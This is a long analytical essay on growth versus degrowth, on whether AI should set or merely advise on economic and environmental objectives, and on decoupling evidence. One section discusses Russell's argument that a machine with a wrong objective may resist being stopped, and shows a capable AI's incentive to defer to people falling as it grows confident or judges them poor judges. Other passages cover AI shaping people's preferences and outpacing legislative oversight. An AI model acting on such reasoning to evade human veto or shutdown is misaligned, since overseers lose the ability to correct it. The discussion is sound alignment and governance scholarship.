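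The economist Timothée Parrique (2025), in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, calls a focus on carbon emissions alone "carbon tunnel vision". Cheaper solar panels do not protect wildlife or stop plastic pollution, and replacing every petrol car with an electric one would reduce emissions but require more minerals. Governments could tax or cap those harms as well, but a single price would work much less well for wildlife than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever someone emits it, while the harm from clearing a hectare of land depends on what lived there.

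### Susskind's objections to degrowth

Susskind argues that a finite planet does not rule out infinite growth, because growth comes from finding more productive ways to use finite resources, and the supply of ideas is practically unlimited. Naudé (2023), in *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, quotes an illustration of this by Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for work on how ideas drive growth. About 100 chemical elements allow more than 94 million recipes that use four of them, and more recipes that use ten than there have been seconds since the Big Bang.

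People still have to find useful ideas. Naudé cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, so each advance now takes far more research. Susskind's remedies include using AI to find ideas, as AlphaFold did with protein structures.

Parrique replies that Susskind confuses what might be possible over thousands of years with what countries can do in the next few decades. Airlines keep planes for 20 to 25 years, so even a carbon-free airliner invented tomorrow would do little to reduce aviation's emissions this decade, whereas flying less would cut them at once. This argument is strongest where equipment lasts a long time and has no clean substitute yet, and weaker for electricity, where clean substitutes are already on sale.

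Susskind also warns that freezing GDP per person at its current level worldwide would mean either leaving 800 million people in extreme poverty or slashing the incomes of the other 7.1 billion. But few supporters of degrowth propose a worldwide freeze. Parrique wants rich countries that overuse resources to decide democratically to produce and consume less, while poorer countries still grow. Cowen objects in Conversations with Tyler that China, India and others grew by selling to rich countries and adopting their technology. A planned contraction in Europe could therefore eliminate jobs in Bangladesh unless the plan replaced the lost trade.

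Susskind thinks supporters of degrowth should admit that they are calling for deliberate recessions. Parrique largely accepts this, writing that the economy would get smaller whatever people called it. He describes degrowth as a controlled recession to prevent a worse one, with shorter working hours and guaranteed jobs to limit unemployment. No country has tried this on purpose, so ordinary recessions are poor evidence about it, and there is little good evidence that it would work.

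He also grants that few politicians could win an election by promising degrowth. Finally, he argues that degrowth is the safer mistake, because a country can start growing again but people cannot recover the biosphere if green growth fails. This understates the harm of mistaken degrowth, because growth compounds. A country that stopped growing for 20 years and then returned to 2 per cent a year would stay about a third poorer than it would have been, unless it later grew faster to catch up. That is a large loss, but a country might recover from it, whereas faster growth could not restore extinct species.

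### Growth and the contest over fixed shares

Another argument for growth is that it makes helping the poor politically easier. Suppose that a rich group receives £70 billion a year and a poor group £30 billion. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year for ten years, total income reaches about £122 billion. The government could give the whole increase to the poor group, raising its income to £52 billion, without taking anything from the rich group. If the economy does not grow, every extra pound for the poor has to come from the rich, who will probably resist.

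Alessio Terzi, an economist at the European Commission, argues that without growth, taxation comes close to a zero-sum game, in which one person can gain only what another loses. Naudé thinks the West already shows the results of slower growth. Growth there has slowed since the 1950s and 1960s, and Naudé links this to trade wars, hostility to migrants and falling trust in government. In the United States, the share of people who trust the government fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 17 per cent in 2019. The Vietnam War and Watergate also happened in that period and may explain some of the decline. The American economy still grew a great deal over those 55 years, so the figures cannot show what happens when growth stops.

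Naudé, too, supports Susskind's position only in part. In *Melancholy Hues*, Naudé (2023) concludes that neither green growth nor degrowth will keep humanity within the planet's limits, and expects some form of societal collapse.

In *A response to Alessio Terzi*, Parrique answers that sharing a finite planet is already a zero-sum game. He cites an estimate that people could emit another 380 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. When one country uses part of that budget, less is left for the others, and GDP growth does not enlarge it. Growth also does not ensure that the poor receive the gains. In Australia, the top tenth of earners took 93 per cent of the gains from growth between 2009 and 2019.

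One side is describing money income, which can grow, and the other is describing the carbon budget, which cannot. Disputes over wages may therefore become easier to settle in the same year that disputes over flights become harder. Growth makes it possible to help the poor without taking from the rich, but a government still has to provide that help. An AI with a growth objective would have no reason to recommend it unless the objective also included how people share the gains.

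### How much faster could AI make growth?

Advanced AI could strengthen the case for growth by speeding up research, including research on clean technology. Faster research would ease the shortage of new ideas that Naudé describes. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what AI will do and how quickly firms will adopt it.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier estimates by Daron Acemoglu, Filippucci and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel, and Anton Korinek. It also reports a survey of economists, AI experts and others about the United States. O'Neill and colleagues discuss a high-end forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the table, productivity means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

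| Forecast | Effect on growth | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth | Most tasks that AI can affect soon are of low value, or AI cannot yet do them reliably |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Adds 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to productivity growth | Sectors that make little use of AI hold back the total |
| Aghion and Bunel | Adds 0.5 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth | AI does the tasks that GPT-4 could do with supporting software, and the gains fade unless AI also produces new ideas |
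| Economists in the survey, if AI advances rapidly | GDP grows by 3.5 per cent a year in 2050 | AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, but its economic effects take time |
| Korinek | Productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year | AI can do nearly all work, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income |
| Aschenbrenner | GDP grows by 30 per cent a year or more by about 2030 | AI takes over AI research and improves itself very quickly |

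The economists in the survey gave rapid progress only a 14 per cent chance, and their median forecast without assuming it was 2.5 per cent growth a year. Growth of 3.5 per cent instead would make the American economy 25 per cent larger by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists' reasons for caution included slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of power and chips. They were also very unsure, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2050 after rapid progress. AI experts expected more, with a median of 5.3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

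The survey ended in February 2026, so its probabilities do not reflect later advances in AI. However, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy and less about how soon it would arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar group of "economic skeptics", who may expect very capable AI but doubt that it will transform the economy before the 2040s. Because their doubts are about economic effects, more capable models alone do not prove them wrong.

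Faster growth is not necessarily cleaner. At 2 per cent a year, an economy doubles in 35 years, and at 30 per cent it doubles in less than three. Total environmental damage would stay level only if the damage per pound of output halved each time the economy doubled. AI might design better solar cells that quickly, but factories and power lines take longer to build. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and climate, and finds that it makes climate change worse. In the model, AI can raise productivity and automate tasks. In the cautious version, it raises productivity by only 0.265 per cent over a decade.

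Very fast growth could also make pricing damage less effective, because a carbon tax that suited this year's economy could be far too low for one twice the size. Defenders of growth who expect it to be explosive therefore have good reason to prefer the caps that O'Neill and colleagues want.

### What defenders of growth already concede

None of the strongest arguments for growth supports telling an AI to maximise measured GDP. Cowen thinks GDP gives more weight to what is easy to measure than to what contributes to welfare. His alternative measure, Wealth Plus, corrects some of this, and rights and environmental protection limit how anyone may pursue it. An AI that raised GDP by making people work longer hours in dirtier air could fail by Cowen's standard as well as by the Doughnut's.

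In *Growth*, Susskind (2024) rejects degrowth but argues that growth should no longer be society's top priority. Parrique describes this position as close to "weak degrowth" because it challenges the dominance of growth in politics. It also resembles agrowth, except that Susskind still thinks the world needs more growth and wants policy to change the kind of growth it gets.

Supporters of Cowen and of the Doughnut could therefore give an AI many of the same limits, but they would disagree about what it should do once a policy met them all. Cowen's supporters would want it to keep looking for ways to make people richer in the broad sense, because even a slightly higher growth rate makes a very large difference over a century. The Doughnut's supporters would say that people had enough and that pursuing more growth would risk breaching the limits.

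According to a summary of his book by the speakers' agency Leigh Bureau, Susskind argues that societies will sometimes have to choose less growth for the sake of other goals, and that these are moral decisions that must involve all citizens as well as politicians and experts.

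## The case that an AI should advise and leave the objective to people

Susskind's view that citizens should make these moral choices fits a third position, which takes no side between growth and sustainability. Its supporters want an AI to work out what society would give up by pursuing each aim, and let people choose. In the invented choice between a ring road and a tram line, the AI would report that choosing the tram line means 10 fewer points of income but 10 more of health and 20 more of environment. A council could then debate in public whether that exchange was worth making.

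### The circularity in non-political optimisation

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that software cannot search for the best policy until someone has defined "best". People define it differently, so they have to negotiate a definition, which is a political process. Rehak therefore finds it circular to present AI as a source of ideology-free solutions, as some enthusiasts do. A government that turns to AI to escape a political dispute has to settle the dispute before the AI can start.

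AI tasks need more negotiation when people disagree about the goal or the method. Predicting when a factory machine will break down needs very little, because hardly anyone objects to either. Parents and teachers may agree that pupils should learn more but object to software that tracks children's behaviour and friendships. With world hunger, people disagree even about which options to consider. Someone has to decide whether the AI should consider cancelling debts, rewriting trade treaties or redistributing food, and who would pay.

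Rehak also imagines an AI that calculates that a city without cars would be optimal. Residents would immediately ask how the system had modelled the city and whose priorities it had used. The argument would be much the same as if a politician had proposed the plan.

The circularity argument shows that optimisation cannot supply its own objective. It does not show that people must agree on everything first, since they could try a rough objective and revise it after seeing the recommendations. It also doesn't rule out giving an AI power once they have agreed. Rehak's view that language models recombine words without knowledge is out of date, but the argument does not depend on it, because even a perfect forecaster would need some basis for deciding whether a quieter street is worth a longer commute.

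Rehak doubts that better advice would achieve much for sustainability either. Governments already know about deforestation and overfishing, and Rehak thinks the main obstacle to action is power, not missing information. Even an AI that assessed every option accurately would not remove that obstacle.

### Three choices before a machine can set taxes

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, ask what people would still have to decide if they agreed on an aim. In their thought experiment, a country wants to reduce economic inequality and lets a reinforcement learning system set its taxes to do so. They do not recommend this, and they admit that such agreement is unlikely. Even with agreement, policymakers would have to make three choices before the system could start.

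| Choice | Options | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Equality of income, wealth or opportunity, or a mixture | The system might make people equal by making everyone poorer, unless the objective also protects the worst-off |
| The variables it may change | What to tax, the rates, the exemptions and the credits | Anything outside the objective counts for nothing, so each extra power creates new ways to do harm |
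| The data it may see | Incomes, wealth, attitudes and behaviour, in detail | More data could improve the policy but would reduce privacy |

These choices affect one another. Tax offices have better records of how much money people have than of what they can do with it, so the available data would favour an objective based on money. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights by linking personal records from several sources.

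The system would then learn by experimenting. To find out whether a top tax rate of 45 per cent reduces inequality more than one of 40 per cent, it would have to try both, on different groups or in different years, and compare what people did. The results of ordinary policy experiments often do not hold elsewhere. This system would avoid that problem by experimenting on the population it governed, but, as Mökander and Schroeder point out, that would turn the population into experimental subjects. Some taxpayers would pay more partly so that the system could learn. The experiments would also have no natural end, because the economy keeps changing.

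Governments already run pilot schemes, so experimenting is not wrong in itself. Mökander and Schroeder also worry that the system would learn how to change people's attitudes as well as their behaviour. In theory, people choose the ends and science supplies the means. A system that shaped what taxpayers wanted would in effect be choosing the ends too, and their approval would no longer be good evidence that its policy was right. None of this requires a software fault, and a system that did exactly what the country had asked could still crowd out other values, such as individual freedom.

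An advisory AI could avoid experimenting on the public by testing taxes in a simulation, although the quality of its advice would then depend on how closely the simulated taxpayers behave like real ones. Mökander and Schroeder also see a benefit in either arrangement, because a government that wants to use such a system has to write down its aims, and the public can then dispute them. Few people understand the details of a tax code, but many can discuss whether taxes should aim at equal incomes or equal opportunities.

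### A machine that is unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a machine any fixed objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can seldom specify what they want completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with the wrong objective may resist being stopped. Under the three principles he proposes instead, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he counts requests, commands and even inaction as behaviour.

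Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer to people. Suppose it estimates that a reform has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting people by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of harming them by 10.

| What the machine does | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Carries out the reform | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the reform and lets people veto it | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

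Letting people decide is best because they will stop the reform if it would harm them. If *U* is the benefit to people and *E* means the expected value, the general result is:

*E*[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(*E*[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of allowing a veto, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. This assumes that people judge the reform correctly. If they get it wrong with probability *e*, the value of a veto falls to 6 − 10*e*, which is worse than acting without allowing one when *e* is above 0.4. A machine that was certain the reform was good would also gain nothing by asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds that, when people are not fully rational, a machine will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want, though this may not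 be sufficient.

The machine therefore has less incentive to defer as it becomes more confident, or if it concludes that people are poor judges. It might well conclude this about decisions whose effects take a century to appear.

The example also treats "people" as if they had one set of preferences. If the reform would help 60 per cent of voters and harm the other 40 per cent, information about exactly what everyone wanted would not be enough to determine what the machine should do. Russell lists this among the unsolved problems and, in *How to make AI that works, for us* (Science Focus), compares it to the old question of how a moral government should act.

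Asking people for their preferences can also encourage them to exaggerate. Suppose Anna wants income to have a weight of 0.6, Ben wants 0.2, and the machine uses the average, 0.4. If Anna claims to want 1, the average rises to 0.6, the weight she wants. Ben can reply by claiming to want 0, and the machine then uses a weight of 0.5 and has false information about both of them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), which extends Russell's approach to several people, identifies this incentive, and its experiments confirm that people's demonstrations can misrepresent their preferences.

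A common proposal for setting an AI's objective is to add up everyone's preferences. Researchers often justify this with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs. Supporters of green growth and degrowth do not meet this condition because they disagree about how fast emissions can fall, as well as about what matters.

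Preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person as they were in 2022 or as they will be in 2035, and warns that the machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A machine can also misread people's behaviour. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus has not shown that they want a city built for cars, and people not yet born have no behaviour to observe. Russell's proposal makes it less likely that a machine will relentlessly pursue a badly written objective, but someone must still decide whose preferences count and how much.

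### The central-bank argument for delegation

Voters might choose a good objective and then elect politicians who don't keep to it. For example, a government that has promised to raise its carbon tax every year has a strong reason to skip the increase before an election. An AI with a fixed mandate would not have that reason, because it does not run for office.

Central banks are the usual precedent. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, explains in an article for the Cato Institute that ministers who controlled the money supply could print money instead of asking the legislature to approve taxes. Legislatures therefore delegate monetary policy to officials with secure jobs and a mandate such as keeping inflation low.

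*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) makes a broader case for delegation. Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" that makes better policies than human experts for any goal people give it, although nobody can work out how. The argument has three premises: politics should first identify a society's fundamental values, governments should carry out the policies that best serve those values, and AI may become better than people at finding such policies in some areas. If all three are true, refusing to use the box means accepting worse policies.

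Sætra answers the objection that nobody would understand an AI's reasoning by arguing that politicians do not follow all of their economists' reasoning either, and can judge a policy by its results. Judging by results works well for hospital waiting lists, which change within months, but badly for the climate or the survival of species, where a mistake may take decades to show.

Sætra requires that people set the fundamental goals democratically and have a way to intervene or reduce the machines' role, and suggests that a human council could oversee the machines. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra says that every society combines technocracy and democracy but warns against going "all out". Sætra and supporters of advisory AI agree that people should choose the basic goals, but they disagree about who should decide when those goals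 conflict in a particular case.

*The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (van 't Klooster, 2020) shows that central bankers often make such decisions despite having a mandate. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It chose not to raise interest rates, arguing that a rise would have put 250,000 more people out of work. The European Central Bank's main goal is stable prices, but it must also support the Union's wider aims, which include sustainable development. The US Federal Reserve's mandate lists employment, prices and interest rates, with no rule for when they conflict. An AI with a mandate for "prosperity and sustainability" would have at least as much room to choose.

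In 1964 the economist Paul Samuelson told the US Congress that a truly independent central bank had no place in American life. Van ’t Klooster uses the name "Samuelson's principle" for the underlying idea that elected governments should be able to reverse experts' decisions. Van ’t Klooster rejects the principle because it would also rule out independent competition authorities and environmental commissions, and argues that an elected government may delegate if it judges that better policy is worth the loss of control. But van ’t Klooster thinks central banks still need reform, because their powers have grown since the 2008 financial crisis while their mandates have barely changed.

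Much therefore depends on who writes the mandate and who can revoke it. Tucker wants the legislature to set a goal it can monitor, to decide in advance any major effects on the distribution of income, and to keep the power to change or withdraw the mandate. Legislators must also understand what they have delegated well enough to explain it to voters. They could probably do this for an inflation target of 2 per cent, but probably not for a weighted index of 40 economic and environmental indicators.

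Tucker also thinks central bankers keep to their mandates because they want the respect of the public and their peers. An AI might have no such motive, so its designers would need another method of keeping it to its mandate, and legislators would need evidence that the method worked.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that the comparison with central banks fails if an AI is far more capable than its overseers. Delegation works when a legislature can monitor an agency, assess its performance and revoke its powers. A very capable AI might understand the legislature much better than the legislature understood it. The legislature could keep a legal right to switch the AI off but not know when to use it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that citizens of a democracy should share control equally and be able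 to contest decisions, and that good results from an AI would not guarantee either.

### How advice steers

An AI that only advises avoids some of these problems, but it still influences the choice. Rehak argues that no data or model can be neutral, because someone has to decide what to include. For example, police software that predicts where crime will happen from the number of past offences may point to one set of neighbourhoods, but if it also counts the value of the damage, it will point mainly to business and financial districts.

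The baseline matters in economic advice. Suppose an economy would grow by 81 per cent over 30 years if there were no climate damage. A climate policy would make it 1 per cent smaller than that, while doing nothing would let the damage make it 3 per cent smaller. An AI could accurately report any of the following:

- The policy costs 1 per cent of GDP, compared with a future without climate damage.
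- The policy raises GDP by 2 per cent, compared with doing nothing.
- With the policy, the economy grows by 79 per cent.

A minister who saw only the first statement might well reject a policy that the second would have made attractive.

The list of options can have a similar effect. An official who likes compromise might pick a carbon tax of £40 a tonne from a list of £20, £40 and £60, but £80 from a list of £40, £80 and £120. Defaults also matter. If one plan takes effect unless a committee objects, a busy committee has to do extra work to reject it but not to accept it. Language models can also have leanings that may affect which options they list.

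*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that a single recommendation can anchor people's judgement, so that they start from it and adjust too little. It also cites evidence that conversations with an AI can change voters' preferences on contested issues. It recommends offering several options, having people check the AI's output, and making the AI's help optional. Several options are better than one, but someone still has to choose them. A parliament could let the government and the opposition each choose a baseline and a set of options, and have the AI analyse both. The advice still would not be neutral, but it would be easier to see how it steers the decision.

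### Losing the ability to overrule the adviser

Officials can reject bad advice only if they can recognise it. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes research on automation bias showing that people who rely too heavily on automated recommendations become worse at noticing errors and intervening. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), beginners who use AI may never acquire the skills needed to take over from it, and experts also rely on it too much, especially when working slightly outside their own field. Ministers often move between departments, so they spend much of their careers outside their own field.

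Some of this evidence comes from tasks such as writing essays rather than making national policy. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) applies the concern to public case workers, who might hand over more and more of their judgement to an AI assistant, but this is a prediction rather than a finding.

The damage could be hard to detect. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that citizens who delegate lawmaking remain in charge only while they can understand, criticise and replace their representatives. A finance ministry that stopped making its own forecasts might receive excellent advice for ten years. If the advice then went wrong, the ministry might have nobody left who could tell.

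AI's effect on how well voters understand policy may depend on which work it takes over. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models an economy in which people use knowledge from their jobs to judge public policies. At a port, for example, a customs specialist understands inspections, while a coordinator understands how inspections, ships and railways fit together and so can better judge a plan to expand the port. In the model, voters understand complex policies better when AI takes over specialists' tasks, because more people then work as coordinators. When AI takes over coordination instead, voters' understanding falls and politicians have less reason to design policies well. Firms may automate coordination even when the gain in output is small, because they do not bear the political consequences.

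Bonomi's model is about voters, and the survey data behind it show only a correlation between certain jobs and certain kinds of knowledge. But weighing income against health and forests is coordination work, so if a similar effect occurred inside governments, an AI that compared whole policies would harm officials' understanding more than one that estimated how many people would take a tram.

AI could also help legislators and the public find out what an agency decided and why, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes. Many of them now lack the time or expertise to do this. *AI as Part of Self* blames the loss of skills on delegating to AI without clear boundaries, and suggests requiring an AI to justify its answers, state how uncertain it is and draw on varied sources. A ministry could also ask officials to rank the options before they see the AI's analysis.

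Such rules take effort to keep up. Russell expects that a well-designed AI might offer to do less so that people can still run their own affairs. But he fears that people would find this tiring and build machines that were "just a little more helpful".

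## Whether growth conflicts with health and a stable environment

A parliament that chose the objective itself, rather than leaving it to an AI, would still need to know how much of one aim it must give up to get more of another. If GDP can rise while environmental damage falls quickly, people would have little reason to object to an AI that pursued growth within pollution limits. Otherwise, they have to decide whether the extra income is worth the damage. The evidence varies by environmental problem and between rich and poor countries.

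### Planetary boundaries and unmet needs

Scientists have proposed limits, called planetary boundaries, for nine processes that keep the Earth stable, such as the climate and the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus through soil and water. The limits are set relative to conditions in the Holocene, the mild period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of lasting damage but does not mean a collapse has begun.

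The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) assesses the nine planetary boundaries every year. In *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025), it added ocean acidification to the six already crossed. PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) again counts seven. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that all seven are getting worse. Four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to living ecosystems, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, and new substances such as synthetic chemicals. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within safe limits worldwide.

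*Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (Fanning and Raworth, 2025) tracks these boundaries alongside the Doughnut's social minimums from 2000 to 2022. It expresses overshoot as a percentage of the safe range. For carbon dioxide, that range runs from the pre-industrial concentration of about 280 parts per million to the boundary of 350, a span of 70. By 2021–22 the concentration had reached 416, which is 66 past the boundary, an overshoot of 94 per cent.

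World GDP more than doubled over the period. The share of people below the minimum on the median social indicator fell from 47 to 35 per cent, but progress would have to be about five times as fast to meet every social minimum by 2030. Overshoot on the median ecological indicator rose from 75 to 96 per cent. Fanning and Raworth conclude that putting growth first has failed to bring humanity into the Doughnut.

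A defender of growth could read the same figures differently, because one cannot tell from them how many people would have lacked clean cooking fuel or health care if the economy had stood still. Some of the social indicators also have little obvious connection with GDP, such as the share of people living under autocratic governments, which rose from 46 to 71 per cent. Among the ecological indicators, farmers' use of nitrogen fertiliser rose by 44 per cent, much more slowly than GDP, which is relative decoupling. The production of hazardous chemicals more than doubled, roughly keeping pace with GDP.

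Fanning and Raworth also divided countries into three groups by income per person. Each figure below is a median across several indicators for 2017. Environmental damage counts against the country that consumes a product, wherever it was made.

| | Poorest 40% of countries | Middle 40% | Richest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 42% | 43% | 15% |
| People below a social minimum | 60% | 29% | 6.6% |
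| Overshoot of an equal share per person | 1% | 96% | 273% |
| Share of global overshoot | 4% | 52% | 44% |

No group of countries was in the Doughnut, the space where everyone's basic needs are met within ecological limits. The poorest countries came close to staying within those limits, but most of their people fell short of a typical social minimum. In the richest countries, most people reached that minimum, but the countries far exceeded the limits. This pattern fits the view that growth meets needs and causes environmental damage. However, it comes from comparing different countries at one moment, so it cannot show whether a rich country could now become cleaner while still growing.

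### What counts as cutting emissions fast enough

Studies of decoupling follow the same countries over time to see whether their economies grow faster than their emissions or resource use. In 2020, Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 of these studies, covering emissions, energy and materials. They found that relative decoupling, in which emissions or resource use grow more slowly than GDP, was common. Lasting absolute decoupling, in which they fall while GDP grows, was rare, although some industrialised countries had recently cut carbon dioxide while growing. They concluded that decoupling at the rates seen so far could not deliver the large, rapid cuts that climate targets require.

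Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, looked for rich countries whose carbon dioxide emissions fell between 2013 and 2019 while GDP rose every year. They counted consumption-based emissions, which include those from making imported goods, so a country could not qualify by closing its steelworks and importing steel. Of the 36 countries they assessed, 11 qualified, including Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Emissions in the 11 fell by an average of 1.6 per cent a year. At their existing rates, these countries would take an average of 223 years to cut emissions by 95 per cent.

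Vogel and Hickel defined "fast enough" by starting with the amount of carbon dioxide that people could still emit from 2020 with a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They gave each country a share in proportion to its population. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, put the global budget at 500 billion tonnes, or roughly 57 tonnes per person. The average Briton's consumption caused 6.9 tonnes of emissions in 2022. By the end of that year, Britain had used about 20 of the 57 tonnes per person, and the rest would last a little over five years at the same rate.

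By this standard, the 11 countries needed to be cutting emissions by an average of 30 per cent a year by 2025. Britain came closest, but it had managed only 3.1 per cent a year of the 16 per cent it needed. When Vogel and Hickel repeated the test for a limit of 1.7°C, cuts still had to become more than eight times as fast on average by 2025, though in Britain they only had to double.

These results do not by themselves show that growth is the obstacle. Emissions equal GDP multiplied by emissions per pound of GDP, so if *m* is the yearly cut in emissions, *g* is GDP growth and *d* is the yearly cut in emissions per pound:

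1 − *m* = (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*)

The table gives the value of *d* that a country would need for a modest cut and for the 30 per cent cut.

| Change in GDP | To cut emissions by 5% | To cut emissions by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 2% | 6.9% | 31.4% |
| Stays level | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Shrinks by 3% | 2.1% | 27.8% |

Ending growth makes a 5 per cent cut in emissions considerably easier but a 30 per cent cut only slightly easier. Global fossil emissions fell by only about 5 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy. A country that did nothing but shrink its economy would therefore fall almost as far short of the cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C as one that kept growing.

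Vogel and Hickel reject this way of modelling their proposal. They argue that post-growth policy would cut particular things, such as sports utility vehicles, flights and fast fashion, rather than GDP as a whole. Because these are carbon-intensive, cutting them would also lower emissions per pound of GDP, and it would free workers and factories to insulate homes and build wind turbines. If so, the case for post-growth depends on which activities shrink, and a supporter of agrowth could back many of the same measures.

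### Newer counts of countries that decoupled

More countries have cut emissions while growing since Vogel and Hickel's study, though the counts use different methods.

| Count | Period | Emissions counted | Countries that cut them while GDP grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogel and Hickel | 2013–19 | Consumption-based carbon dioxide | 11 of 36 rich countries |
| ECIU | 2015–23 | Consumption-based carbon dioxide | 43 of 113 countries |
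| Le Quéré and colleagues | 2019–25 | Fossil carbon dioxide released within each country | 59 countries worldwide |

The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British non-profit, carried out the second count. Green's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* reports that economies producing 92 per cent of world GDP had decoupled. That figure includes both absolute decoupling and relative decoupling, in which emissions still rise. Countries that had decoupled absolutely produced 46 per cent of world GDP, up from 38 per cent in 2006–15, according to Human Progress's repost of ECIU's figures. ECIU's *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025) reports that changing the start and end dates did not alter the long-term trend, although the pandemic caused temporary swings.

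In *A response to Corinne Le Quéré*, Parrique objects that the third count, by the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues, leaves out emissions from making imports, as well as gases such as methane. In 2023, emissions within France were equal to only 72 per cent of the footprint of what people there consumed. Parrique had consumption data for 35 of the 59 countries and found that the footprints of 9 had grown between 2019 and 2024, including Luxembourg's by 24 per cent and Belgium's by 8 per cent.

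This corrects the count but doesn't overturn it, because the footprints of the other 26 countries did not rise. Ritchie (2021), in *Many countries have decoupled economic growth from CO₂ emissions*, had already found that many reductions remained after counting emissions from goods made abroad. Absolute decoupling of economic growth from carbon dioxide emissions is therefore real and spreading, and the dispute is now mainly about its speed.

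World emissions depend on growing economies as well as on countries that are cutting their emissions. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. It attributes the fall partly to solar and wind power and partly to disruption to oil supplies from the conflict with Iran. According to China National Radio's report on Le Quéré and colleagues' study (2026), economic growth and changes in energy use could add 2.59 billion tonnes a year between 2025 and 2028. On current trends, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles would offset 64 per cent of that increase, and faster deployment would offset about 80 per cent, so emissions would rise in either case.

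The evidence is less favourable to green growth where no clean substitute exists. A country's material footprint is the total weight of metals, minerals, fossil fuels and crops used to supply what its people consume. *Evaluating decoupling Evidence Examining Timeframes* (2026) finds that some countries do show absolute decoupling from materials in updated UN data, contrary to earlier studies. The result depends heavily on the period chosen. Material use in Spain rose from 3.4 tonnes per person in 1861 to 13.4 in 2019, so a fall over one recent decade could be part of a much longer rise. Weight is also a crude measure of harm, because a tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of pesticide.

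### How a rebound reduces savings

Forecasts of green growth usually rely on efficiency, so they have to allow for the rebound effect. A driver who covers 10,000 km a year in a car that burns 8 litres per 100 km uses 800 litres. With a new car that burns 6 litres per 100 km, the driver would use 600 litres and save 200 if nothing else changed.

Each kilometre now costs less, so the driver covers 11,000 km and uses 660 litres. The saving falls to 140 litres, 30 per cent less than expected. This loss is called direct rebound. The driver then spends the money saved on a short flight that burns the equivalent of 50 litres. The final saving is 90 litres, and the total rebound is 55 per cent. A rebound above 100 per cent would be the Jevons paradox.

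Direct rebounds for heating and driving in rich countries are usually below 30 per cent. Estimates for whole economies are higher and much less certain, because they include the effects of cheaper energy on prices, investment and growth. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed such estimates in 2021 and concluded that rebounds may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. Rebounds of that size would slow green growth but not make it impossible.

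Rebounds are a reason to trust predicted savings less than measured ones. If a country's consumption-based emissions have fallen, the figures already include any extra driving prompted by more efficient cars. Rebounds can also be beneficial. When a poor family insulates its home and then heats a bedroom that used to be damp, energy use falls by less than an engineer predicted, but the children may be healthier.

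### Income, life expectancy and satisfaction

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against national income per person. Life expectancy rises steeply with income among poor countries, but the curve is almost flat among rich ones, where other things matter more. Americans born in 2023 could expect to live about 78 years and Spaniards about 84, although the United States is much richer.

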